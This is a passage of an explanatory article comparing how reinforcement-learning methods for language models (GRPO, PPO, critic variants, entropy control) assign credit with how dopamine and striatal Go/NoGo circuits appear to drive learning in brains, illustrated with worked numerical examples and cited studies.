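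The perfect critic's credits add up to +0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.25. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPPO* that this works for any response, because the chances in between cancel out. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a group baseline gives the whole +0.75 to every token, including those in the sign error. PPO with λ = 1 subtracts the current chance from the final reward, so the error gets some credit, but less than the steps around it.

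Over many responses, training makes the error less likely on average, even though it received +0.75 in this one. Suppose the model makes the error 20% of the time when it reaches this point, and succeeds 90% of the time when it doesn't. The overall chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80, as in the table. With the group baseline, the average advantage is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 for responses with the error and 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 for those without it. Making one option more likely makes the others less likely, so the push on an option's score depends on how its advantage compares with the average at that point, which is 0.55. The average push on the error's score is therefore 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.55) = −0.08. A perfect critic gives the same average push, 0.2 × (−0.40 − 0) = −0.08, but removes noise, so the model needs fewer responses to learn the same thing.

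### Trying again from the same state

A group baseline requires several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy with a language model, because the training program gives it the same prompt eight times and leaves the weights unchanged until the verifier has scored every response, so no attempt affects the next. A person can also retry a problem, but they remember the first attempt, and their synapses may have changed. Most situations in ordinary life never recur in the same form. A brain therefore has to compare each result with what it has learned to expect from similar situations.

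A program can restart a language model halfway through a response. If 32 out of 40 continuations from one point succeed, the chance of success there is about 0.80, and no critic is needed to estimate it. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, note that a method called VinePPO trains models this way, but that generating all the continuations takes a lot of computation. Agents that act in the real world can't always be restarted like this, since a program can't take back an email.

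### How good and bad responses cancel

Comparing responses may divide credit among their tokens even without a critic. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how each token's probability changed after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, and the share that became more likely was about the same in correct and wrong responses. Far fewer tokens moved against their advantage when the training used only correct responses.

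The reason is that all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also moves others. To a first approximation,

change in log probability of token j ∝ Σ A(k) × K(j, k)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the update, A(k) is the advantage of token k, and K(j, k) is how strongly an update for token k also moves token j. Cheng and colleagues estimated K from the network's last layer. It is usually close to zero for two different tokens. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities p and q, it is (1 − p)(1 − q) times the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.3 both times, the first part is 0.49. If it was 99% sure both times, the first part is only 0.0001.

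In a group of eight responses with two correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight use the same phrase in similar contexts, the updates to its probability add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If only the two correct responses and one wrong response use it, the total is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88. According to the cancellation hypothesis, GRPO picks out useful steps because the updates to whatever correct and wrong responses share cancel out, leaving a net increase for whatever is more common in the correct ones.

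To test this, Cheng and colleagues restarted the model just before and just after particular tokens. In both correct and wrong responses, tokens that GRPO had made more likely improved the chance of success more than tokens it had made less likely. The differences were only thousandths, but a single token rarely decides an answer. Training on correct responses alone mostly strengthened formatting and stock phrases, whereas GRPO shifted the emphasis to words important to the reasoning.

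Training programs often split their batches at random, so responses to the same question can end up in different updates, where the credit for steps they share can't cancel properly. Cheng and colleagues kept these responses together and also balanced the number of correct and wrong responses in each update. Average scores on math tests rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The largest gain is partly due to a weak comparison, because ordinary training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed. Balanced updates might also help just because they are steadier. Cancellation can do little about a step that appears in only one response, so if no other response makes the sign error, the error keeps most of its undeserved credit.

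### Critics that miss the turning points

PPO's critic is supposed to estimate how each step changes the chance of success, but it often fails to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, restarted responses 128 times from each of nine points to measure how that chance actually changed. In one response, the model worked out that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across all the responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

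Their remedy uses odds instead of probabilities. In the sign-error example, the odds of success start at 1 to 3. The substitution multiplies them by 12, giving 4 to 1, and the error then multiplies them by 1/6, giving 2 to 3. By Bayes' rule, each factor is the step's probability in responses that will succeed divided by its probability in responses that will fail. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds the factor's logarithm to the log odds, so the TPPO critic produces one number at each position, adds it to a running total and converts the total to a probability. Like an ordinary critic, it learns only from final results.

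This raised average scores on seven mathematics tests from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%. The gains are surprisingly large, given that the new critic was still poor at spotting turning points. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same frozen model with the same loss, the new one got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary one 50.7%. But with λ at 1, PPO needs only the chance of success at each point, and the new critic also estimated this better. During training, the signs of its advantages matched the measured ones 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better baseline for each position rather than from skill at telling good steps from bad ones.

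Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary critics fail because they must judge a partial solution in a single pass through their layers. Finding an error can take more steps of reasoning than one pass allows. A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps, but an ordinary critic doesn't. Their experiments support this explanation. Ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all made errors of about the same size, and the results varied a lot between repeated runs.

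A critic called GenAC writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Given two possible next steps, it picked the better one 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic. Given eight, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20%. Bigger versions of GenAC also did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 made considerably larger errors at this task than the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, even though it is a far stronger model. The chance of success depends both on whether a step is right and on how good the model that has to finish the solution is.

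Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests when trained with GenAC, compared with 50.4% with an improved version of PPO, 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO, another method that uses a group baseline. The gain is modest, and each round of GenAC training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. GRPO was slightly ahead on one test, but repeated runs confirmed GenAC's overall advantage.

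### Token credit without a critic

Li and colleagues' method, OPPO, uses the model itself to estimate the odds of success at each token. The starting odds come from the group's success rate. OPPO then calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once without. If adding the answer makes a token twice as likely, the odds double. Doubling the odds raises a chance of 0.50 to 0.67 but a chance of 0.98 only to 0.99, so tokens get the most credit while the result is still uncertain.

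OPPO is less like a perfect critic than it sounds, because it makes every credit in a correct response positive and every credit in a wrong response negative before a final normalization. The sign error would get +0.40, while the harmless restatement would get nothing. Without this rule, the method rewarded tokens in wrong responses just because they were associated with the right answer, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 43.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), below GRPO's 46.4%. With the rule, it scored 49.5%, or 51.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model did the scoring. Phi-4-mini scored 12.0% with GRPO, 15.3% with OPPO, and 17.0% with OPPO and a larger scoring model. So OPPO seems better at identifying which tokens matter than which are good. On an easier test, its lead over GRPO was less than a point for responses of up to 256 tokens but almost 11 points for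 those over 1,024, as one would expect if giving every token equal credit, as GRPO does, adds more noise to longer responses.

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each token without needing to show the model the answer. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before reward training. A token gets credit if training has made it more likely, relative to the average shift at that position. Another part of the training pushes the sum of these credits towards the response's reward minus the group mean. The reward therefore determines the total credit, and the changes in the model's token probabilities determine how it is divided. When the researchers reversed 25% of the rewards at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% against GRPO's 32.2%. But they ran each experiment only once and didn't compare VIMPO with a well-tuned PPO.

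| Method | Where differences between tokens come from | Model and tests | Score | GRPO in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary critic | Qwen3-8B-Base, seven tests | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| TPPO | Critic that adds up changes in log odds | Qwen3-8B-Base, seven tests | 45.9% | 38.5% |
| GenAC | Critic that reasons in text | Qwen3-8B-Base, six tests | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| OPPO, without a larger model | Effect of showing the answer | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 49.5% | 46.4% |
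| VIMPO | Shift from the starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base, four tests | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues' batching | Cancellation only | Qwen3-4B-Base, six tests | 50.8% | 49.1% |

Every refinement beats GRPO in its own study, but GRPO's score varies widely between studies. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO scored 12.1% on AIME 2024 in Wang and colleagues' study, 19.3% in Kang and colleagues' and 28.3% in Cheng and colleagues'. TPPO's 18.5% is lower than two of these GRPO scores. The studies used different training data and test settings, which apparently affect the scores more than how the method divides credit. An ordinary critic adds little or nothing. Better token-level credit probably does help, especially in long responses, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

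### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons in language models

A model may learn to estimate its chance of success even when training uses no critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to predict success from the residual stream. They then removed the least important inputs, and predictions hardly got worse until fewer than 1% were left. They called the remaining inputs "value neurons", where a "neuron" is one number in the residual stream's vector. They found "dopamine neurons" the same way, using a probe that predicted how much each paragraph had changed the chance of success. In their examples, one of these neurons rose at a key insight and dipped at a logical error.

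The value neurons predict success only moderately well before the model starts to answer. Given one problem that the model goes on to solve and one that it doesn't, they ranked the pair correctly about 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone. The dopamine probe was more useful. When a model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and a program kept the one that the probe scored highest, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, up from 66.1% when the program picked at random.

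The researchers also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained with rewards. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems on a mathematics test.

| Layer changed | Value neurons set to zero | Same number of random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
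| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero had little effect on factual recall. One test score rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, and another fell from 27.2% to 24.2%. This suggests that the change didn't simply break the model. However, small disturbances have many more chances to cause an error in a long derivation than in a short factual answer.

Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different responses might pick out different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with the few positions in the residual stream where activations are very large, in which case removing them could do damage unrelated to reward.

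Even if the neurons represent value and prediction error, that doesn't show that the model learns from them. A model's weights don't change while it writes. In GRPO the advantage comes from the verifier and the group mean, both outside the network, and the update never uses a "dopamine neuron" as its error signal. Such a neuron might still affect what the model writes next, for instance by making it go back after a mistake. The neuron would then be part of the model's reasoning, whereas dopamine in the brain changes the synapses.

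### The seconds after a synapse is active

The evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal comes from experiments that trigger its release artificially. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes one from 2014 by Sho Yagishita and colleagues. They studied dendritic spines, the small bumps where a neuron receives signals, in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum. They released the chemical messenger glutamate at a spine to imitate an incoming signal, then immediately made the neuron fire three times. They repeated this ten times in about a second. At various delays, they used light to make dopamine fibres fire for about 0.3 seconds. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine's volume, which indicates the strength of the connection.

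Dopamine enlarged the spines only if it arrived within a few seconds of the paired activity, according to *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020). This is direct evidence for the fading eligibility trace that PBWM relies on. The experiment didn't involve the circuits that supposedly gate working memory, where the time window could be different.

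With a window this short, a reward that comes minutes after a useful thought can't directly strengthen the synapses that produced it. Dopamine has to arrive sooner, as in the burst that PVLV produces when a valuable item enters memory. The brain therefore needs learned expectations to bridge the delay as well as to provide a baseline. Language models don't need to bridge this delay, because backpropagation gives exact eligibilities for every token, however long the response.

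### What does dopamine signal?

In the standard prediction-error account, which *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews, animals learn by working forwards from a cue to the reward it predicts. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this account with a model called ANCCR, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. Suppose a light came shortly before 90% of an animal's rewards, but shortly before only 20% of moments in general. The difference of 70 percentage points suggests that the light has something to do with the reward.

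One finding about the timing of rewards favours looking back. In most prediction-error models, an animal learns a certain amount from each pairing of a signal and a reward, so more pairings in an hour mean more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each pairing when rewards were further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. With a tenth as many rewards, they learned ten times as much from each, so total learning over a fixed period stayed the same. A retrospective model explains this. GRPO has nothing comparable because its formula doesn't include the time between rewards.

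Other evidence is harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a signal predicted reward, then gave them extra rewards. These weakened the learning more when they came without warning than when another signal preceded them, which the researchers took as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat the two signals as similar. Every reward would then still follow a familiar signal, which would protect the original association. This is possible, but the retrospective account then depends on this extra assumption.

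Dopamine may also carry different signals to different parts of the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or mostly low. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved and barely responded to reward. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. The researchers concluded that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, which is large when the animal does something that the situation didn't predict. In the simplest version, an action with a predicted probability of 0.3 produces an error of 0.7. Training a base model to predict text uses an error of the same form, also without reward.

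When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there as mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to make the same choice again. The same stimulation in the lower striatum did not have this effect. In simulations, this signal alone was not enough for learning from reward, but it could stabilize associations that reward prediction errors had started to form. Dopamine in the lower striatum still behaved like a reward prediction error, so these results add to the standard account without overturning it. They are a bigger problem for PBWM's simplifying assumption that the whole striatum receives a single number.

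PBWM doesn't place its gates in the tail of the striatum, but related evidence comes from a more relevant area. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in two areas of the rat striatum, including one that roughly corresponds to the human caudate. The dopamine tracked errors in predicting neutral signals as well as rewards. This correlation doesn't show that dopamine caused the learning. If it did, a gate could learn to store information that helps predict what happens next even without a reward, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score.

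## Do good and bad outcomes teach in the same way?

In the striatum, a burst of dopamine strengthens recently active synapses on Go cells and weakens those on NoGo cells, and a dip does the reverse. The brain could therefore separately record how well and how badly the same choice has turned out. A language model has only one set of weights, and positive and negative advantages push those weights in opposite directions.

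### Two weights for each action

Collins and Frank, in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)* (2014), gave every action a Go weight G and a NoGo weight N. A critic supplies the prediction error δ, and after each choice the model updates both weights for the action it took:

new G = G + α × G × δ

new N = N − α × N × δ

Here α sets the speed of learning, which can differ between the two weights. The extra G or N on the right, called the Hebbian term, reflects the finding that a synapse changes more when the receiving cell is more active.

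The Hebbian term makes the Go weight (G) better at distinguishing between good actions and the NoGo weight (N) better at distinguishing between bad ones. Suppose both weights start at 1 and every surprise makes α × δ equal to 0.1 or −0.1. A good surprise then multiplies G by 1.1 and N by 0.9. After eight good surprises, an action has a G of 2.14 and an N of 0.43. After ten, it has a G of 2.59 and an N of 0.35. The Go weights of these two actions differ by 0.45, but their NoGo weights differ by only 0.08. If the surprises were bad instead, the NoGo weights would differ by 0.45 and the Go weights by 0.08. Without the Hebbian term, each surprise would add 0.1 to one weight and subtract 0.1 from the other, so the second weight would be redundant.

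To choose, the model combines the weights:

Act = bG × G − bN × N

It then converts the Act values into probabilities with softmax. High dopamine at the moment of choice raises bG and lowers bN, and low dopamine does the opposite. Suppose option A has a G of 1.6 and an N of 1.2, while option B has a G of 0.9 and an N of 0.4.

| Dopamine during the choice | bG | bN | Act for A | Act for B | Chance of choosing A |
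|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 48% |
| High | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Low | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 30% |

The stored weights are the same in every row, but high dopamine reverses the preference for B.

But OpAL's learning rule rarely produces weights like these. In the earlier example, each surprise, good or bad, multiplies the product of G and N by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so N stays close to 1/G for a while. The action with the higher G then usually has the lower N, so dopamine changes how strongly the model prefers that action, but not which action it prefers. Option A, with both G and N high, is more like the result of the rule in *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions*, in which variable outcomes make both weights grow.

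Another problem is that the factor of 0.99 eventually shrinks both weights towards zero. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice*, largely fixed this in a successor called OpAL*, which rescales the prediction errors and learns more slowly as its estimate of the environment's reward level becomes more certain.

### What a second weight is good for

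Jaskir and Frank also asked why a brain would need two weights when ordinary reinforcement learning works with one, and their answer concerns situations where rewards are rare. Suppose the best option gives a reward 30% of the time and the others 20%. A learner that tries the best option usually gets nothing, so its estimate of that option can drop below its estimates of worse options it has hardly tried, and it keeps switching. If the best option gives a reward 80% of the time and the others 70%, the learner can settle on a good one much sooner.

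OpAL* keeps a running estimate of how often it is rewarded overall. Once it has enough evidence that this rate is above one half, it raises bG and lowers bN. It does the opposite when the rate is below one half, so when rewards are rare it relies more on the NoGo weights, which are better at telling bad options apart.

In simulations with a wide range of settings, OpAL* generally chose the best option more often than two standard algorithms and two variants of itself, one with fixed, equal weighting and one without the Hebbian term. Its lead was largest when rewards were rare and there were many options. With only two options and rare rewards, the variant without the Hebbian term had caught up after 1,000 trials. The simulations give good reason to think this design would help an animal that doesn't know what to expect, but they can't show that the brain evolved it for that reason. Engineers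 can often tune a simpler algorithm to the task instead.

### Patients and mice

Researchers can test the theory in people with Parkinson's disease. Patients off medication have too little dopamine for strong bursts, so they should learn poorly from good outcomes. Medication raises dopamine but may also mask the dips, so patients taking it should learn poorly from bad outcomes.

In *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly had patients learn by trial and error which of two Japanese characters was correct. In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80% of the time and character B 20%. The patients then saw A and B paired with other characters, without feedback. Those who had learned mainly from good outcomes should be better at choosing A, and those who had learned mainly from bad outcomes should be better at avoiding B.

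Patients on medication tended to do better at choosing A, and patients off it at avoiding B. This crossover was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither difference was significant on its own (p = 0.14 and 0.07). Each group had only nine patients, after the researchers excluded three medicated patients who failed on the easiest pair. In a second task, with 17 patients on medication and 8 off it, the crossover appeared again, and the difference in avoiding bad options was barely significant.

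Later studies have supported the original finding, which rested on thin evidence. *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) reports that dopamine's effects on telling good options apart and telling bad ones apart have been replicated more than ten times. These effects also appear when people take a drug only after learning. Some of the medication effect must therefore arise during choice, as OpAL allows. The original experiment can't separate this from an effect on learning.

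Experiments on animals can separate the two. Frank describes several in which researchers used light to activate one type of cell just after an action. Activating Go cells made the animal repeat the action, and activating NoGo cells made it avoid the action. In one experiment, Eric Yttri and Joshua Dudman activated the cells only after unusually fast or slow movements. When they activated Go cells after slow movements, the mice became slower, and when they activated NoGo cells after slow movements, the mice became faster. If Go cells only promoted movement, activating them should always have made the mice faster. The results are strong evidence that activating these cells can train an animal to repeat or avoid actions. However, these experiments involved outward actions, so they support the theory of gating only by analogy.

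The usual picture of how NoGo cells learn also has a problem, which Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*. In that picture, an animal that chooses to go left has active Go cells for left and active NoGo cells for right. If going left turns out badly, the dip in dopamine strengthens the active NoGo synapses, which oppose going right. The animal may then become more likely to go left again.

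OpAL avoids this because its equations update only the chosen action, but the brain needs some way to do the same. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that, after a choice, the striatum receives a signal about the chosen action that activates both the Go and NoGo cells for that action. Recordings during spontaneous behaviour support this prediction.

### Best cases and worst cases

Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) interpret the two pathways differently in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. They trained mice to associate some smells with 4 microlitres of water every time, and others with either 2 or 6 microlitres, with equal probability. The average reward was the same, and the mice licked about as much in anticipation for both. But neurons in the striatum responded differently to the two kinds of smell, so their activity carried information about how variable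 the reward was.

To explain this, Lowet and colleagues use a model with many predictions of the same reward. Each prediction learns at one speed from good surprises and at another from bad ones. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises stops moving, on average, when

3 × (6 − V) = V − 2

which gives V = 5. One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises ends up at 3. For the smell that always brings 4 microlitres, both end up at 4. In the model, Go cells tend to carry the optimistic predictions and NoGo cells the pessimistic ones, though NoGo cells fire less as the prediction rises. Imaging and stimulation experiments supported this division. Destroying the dopamine inputs disorganized the information about variability but left the information about the average intact.

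A NoGo cell represents evidence against an action in OpAL, but in Lowet and colleagues' model it represents how poor a reward might be, even when the animal has nothing to decide. In both accounts, the striatum keeps information that a single average would lose. The two accounts may describe different regions, because the signal for variability was strongest in the lower and outer parts of the striatum, while OpAL's actor is supposed to be in the upper part. Frank notes that researchers still need to study how a code for the range of rewards would interact with the opposition between Go and NoGo cells.

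### Training on right or wrong answers alone

A language model's weights contain no such separate record, because equal increases and decreases in a token's score cancel out. The model also has no counterpart to dopamine's effect at the moment of choice. Changing its temperature setting stretches or shrinks the gaps between all token scores but never changes their order.

Right and wrong responses can still have different effects on training. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. One version learned only from its correct responses, which got a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong ones, which got −1. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table gives results for the standard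 MATH test and the harder AIME 2025 exam.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct responses at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

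The model that never received a reward for a correct response did nearly as well as the model trained with GRPO on the first attempt, and slightly better with 256 attempts. Training on correct responses alone also helped on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the model did worse than it had before training. The differences on AIME are less certain because the exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

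A model can learn to give correct responses by training only on its wrong ones. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so lowering the total probability of wrong responses raises the total for correct ones by the same amount. With rewards of 0 and 1, training only on correct responses is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong responses is equivalent to using a baseline of 1. The choice between these baselines does not change the policy gradient on average. In principle, then, both kinds of training have the same effect, and the differences in the table must come from using a limited number of samples and from details of the training program.

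Random sampling can easily make a model lose variety during training. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, half the time with algebra and half the time with a diagram. In a group of eight responses, five might happen to use algebra. Training on correct responses then makes algebra more likely in later groups, and after many rounds the diagram may disappear, although it worked just as well. Training only on wrong responses would change nothing here, because the model never gives one. GRPO would also make no update from a group in which every response is correct, but it can still make one good method more likely than another when some responses are wrong.

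Zhu and colleagues likewise emphasize that learning from mistakes stops once the model no longer makes them. They also show that penalizing a token favours the alternatives that were already more likely. If a wrong response used a token with a probability of 0.6, and the alternatives had 0.3 and 0.1, the update raises the scores of the alternatives in a ratio of 3 to 1. But penalties don't always preserve variety, because penalizing a rare token mostly benefits the most likely one.

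GRPO balances the positive and negative advantages in each group, but Zhu and colleagues also tried weighting correct responses one-tenth as much as wrong ones. This weighting gave the best scores on MATH for every number of attempts up to 64 (tied with PPO at one attempt), and on AIME for every number of attempts above one.

These results may depend on the choice of model. Both models in the study were Qwen models that were already strong at mathematics, so they usually had good alternatives to a wrong answer. A weaker model might move from one wrong answer to another. The second model, Qwen3-4B, could already solve most of the test problems in its "thinking" mode. Training on wrong responses brought its ordinary mode up to about the same level, while training on correct responses alone didn't help.

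The striatum and language models are therefore similar only in that good and bad results have different effects. In OpAL, the effects differ because the brain stores good and bad results in two sets of weights that grow in different ways, and dopamine can later change the balance between them. In a language model, the difference comes mainly from how training uses its samples. The closest match among the brain models is OpAL* without the Hebbian term, which Jaskir and Frank found to be equivalent to an ordinary actor and critic. To create a real parallel, engineers might train one copy of a language model on its successes and another on its failures, then adjust how much each contributes to the choice of the next token.

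## What keeps each system trying new lines of thought?

A learner that always repeats whatever has worked best so far may never find anything better. GRPO also needs variety to learn at all, because a group of responses with identical scores has no effect on the weights. Researchers usually measure a language model's variety by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model starts half its solutions with algebra and half with a diagram, the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. If training shifts the split to 95% algebra and 5% diagrams, the entropy drops to 0.20 nats, and most groups of eight responses will contain no diagrams.

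During reward training, entropy often drops steeply near the start and then stays close to zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

### Why reward lowers entropy

Reinforcing a token that is already likely makes the probabilities more uneven, and reinforcing an unlikely one makes them more even. Penalties do the opposite:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
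| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combine all four effects in one formula. For a small update,

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where Δz is the change in a token's raw score. The covariance is positive if the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an update raises the first score by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The covariance is 0.044, so entropy should fall from 0.500 to about 0.456, which is almost exactly what happens.

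In one type of policy gradient, Δz is proportional to the token's advantage, so entropy falls whenever likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. In the ordinary type, Δz is proportional to the advantage times the probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust every score separately, which isn't true of a real network. Even so, when Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared successive saved versions of models during training in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases.

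Entropy falls because the model's likely choices also tend to be its better ones. Cui and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the covariance was higher for questions that the model usually got right. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, attribute the decline to sampling, because likely tokens come up more often and so updates that lower entropy outnumber those that raise it. But their own mathematics shows that frequency alone isn't enough. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the model picks the first nine times as often, but reinforcing the second changes entropy nine times as much, so the effects would cancel on average if both tokens had the same advantage.

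Random sampling can lower entropy even when no choice is better than another, as the earlier example of algebra and diagrams showed. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that trains on its own responses and gets a reward of 1 for every one. The average update is zero, but individual updates still change the model's probabilities. If a 50/50 split is equally likely to become 60/40 or 40/60, the average is still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such noise lowers expected entropy over many steps. The same is true if every response gets −1.

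Settings that engineers choose, such as the clipping limits in PPO and GRPO, also affect how much a language model explores. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit, which mostly keeps unlikely tokens from becoming more likely, increased entropy, while removing the lower limit decreased it.

### Useful convergence and harmful collapse

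Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance R closely followed the curve

R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a were 10 and b were 60, a model would score 40% at 0.69 nats, 48% at 0.20 and at most 50% at zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted mathematics scores over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points.

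On this view, a model improves by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left. But two quantities that both level off during training can fit such a curve even if neither limits the other, and Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal. Yu and colleagues trained two models with six methods each and found that the methods that kept more entropy weren't consistently more accurate, which counts against a general law. One method, GTPO, pushed entropy close to zero early in training, yet it raised the larger model's score on the MATH-500 test from 36% to 71%.

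Total entropy is a poor guide because it includes variety among mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the parts:

H(all responses) = H(right or wrong) + P(right) × H(right responses) + P(wrong) × H(wrong responses)

Suppose a model is right half the time, using algebra and a diagram equally often, and otherwise makes one of eight equally likely mistakes. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 1.04 = 2.08 nats. If it stops making mistakes but keeps both methods, entropy falls to 0.69, and it loses nothing useful. If it then uses algebra 95% of the time, entropy falls to 0.20. It still solves this problem, but it may do worse on another problem that requires a diagram.

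To measure the second kind of loss, Yu and colleagues sorted valid solutions by strategy and calculated e to the power of the entropy across strategies. The result is an effective number of strategies, which is 2 for an even split between two strategies and 1.22 for a 95-to-5 split. Every method reduced this number, to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. GTPO kept the fewest strategies in both models. It also solved the smallest share of problems in 64 attempts, although its first-attempt accuracy was respectable. This suggests that losing strategies matters, but the study used one training run per method and a single family of models.

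### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, and entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps. The extra randomness made the model worse at finding solutions. With 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 55% of a 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 66% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

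Other methods are more selective. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov restrains the tokens with the highest covariance. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates so that the total increase equals the total decrease. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, their method multiplies the updates that lower entropy by 0.5 and those that raise it by 1.5, making both totals 1.5.

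Luo and colleagues give 10% more weight to the most surprising tenth of the tokens in correct responses, but only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats. These tokens include "but" and "instead", which often introduce a change of approach.

*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an entropy bonus mainly at positions where the model's top candidates have similar probabilities. It also penalizes the model if entropy at those positions drops below a fraction of its initial level.

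| Method | Model | GRPO in the same study | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
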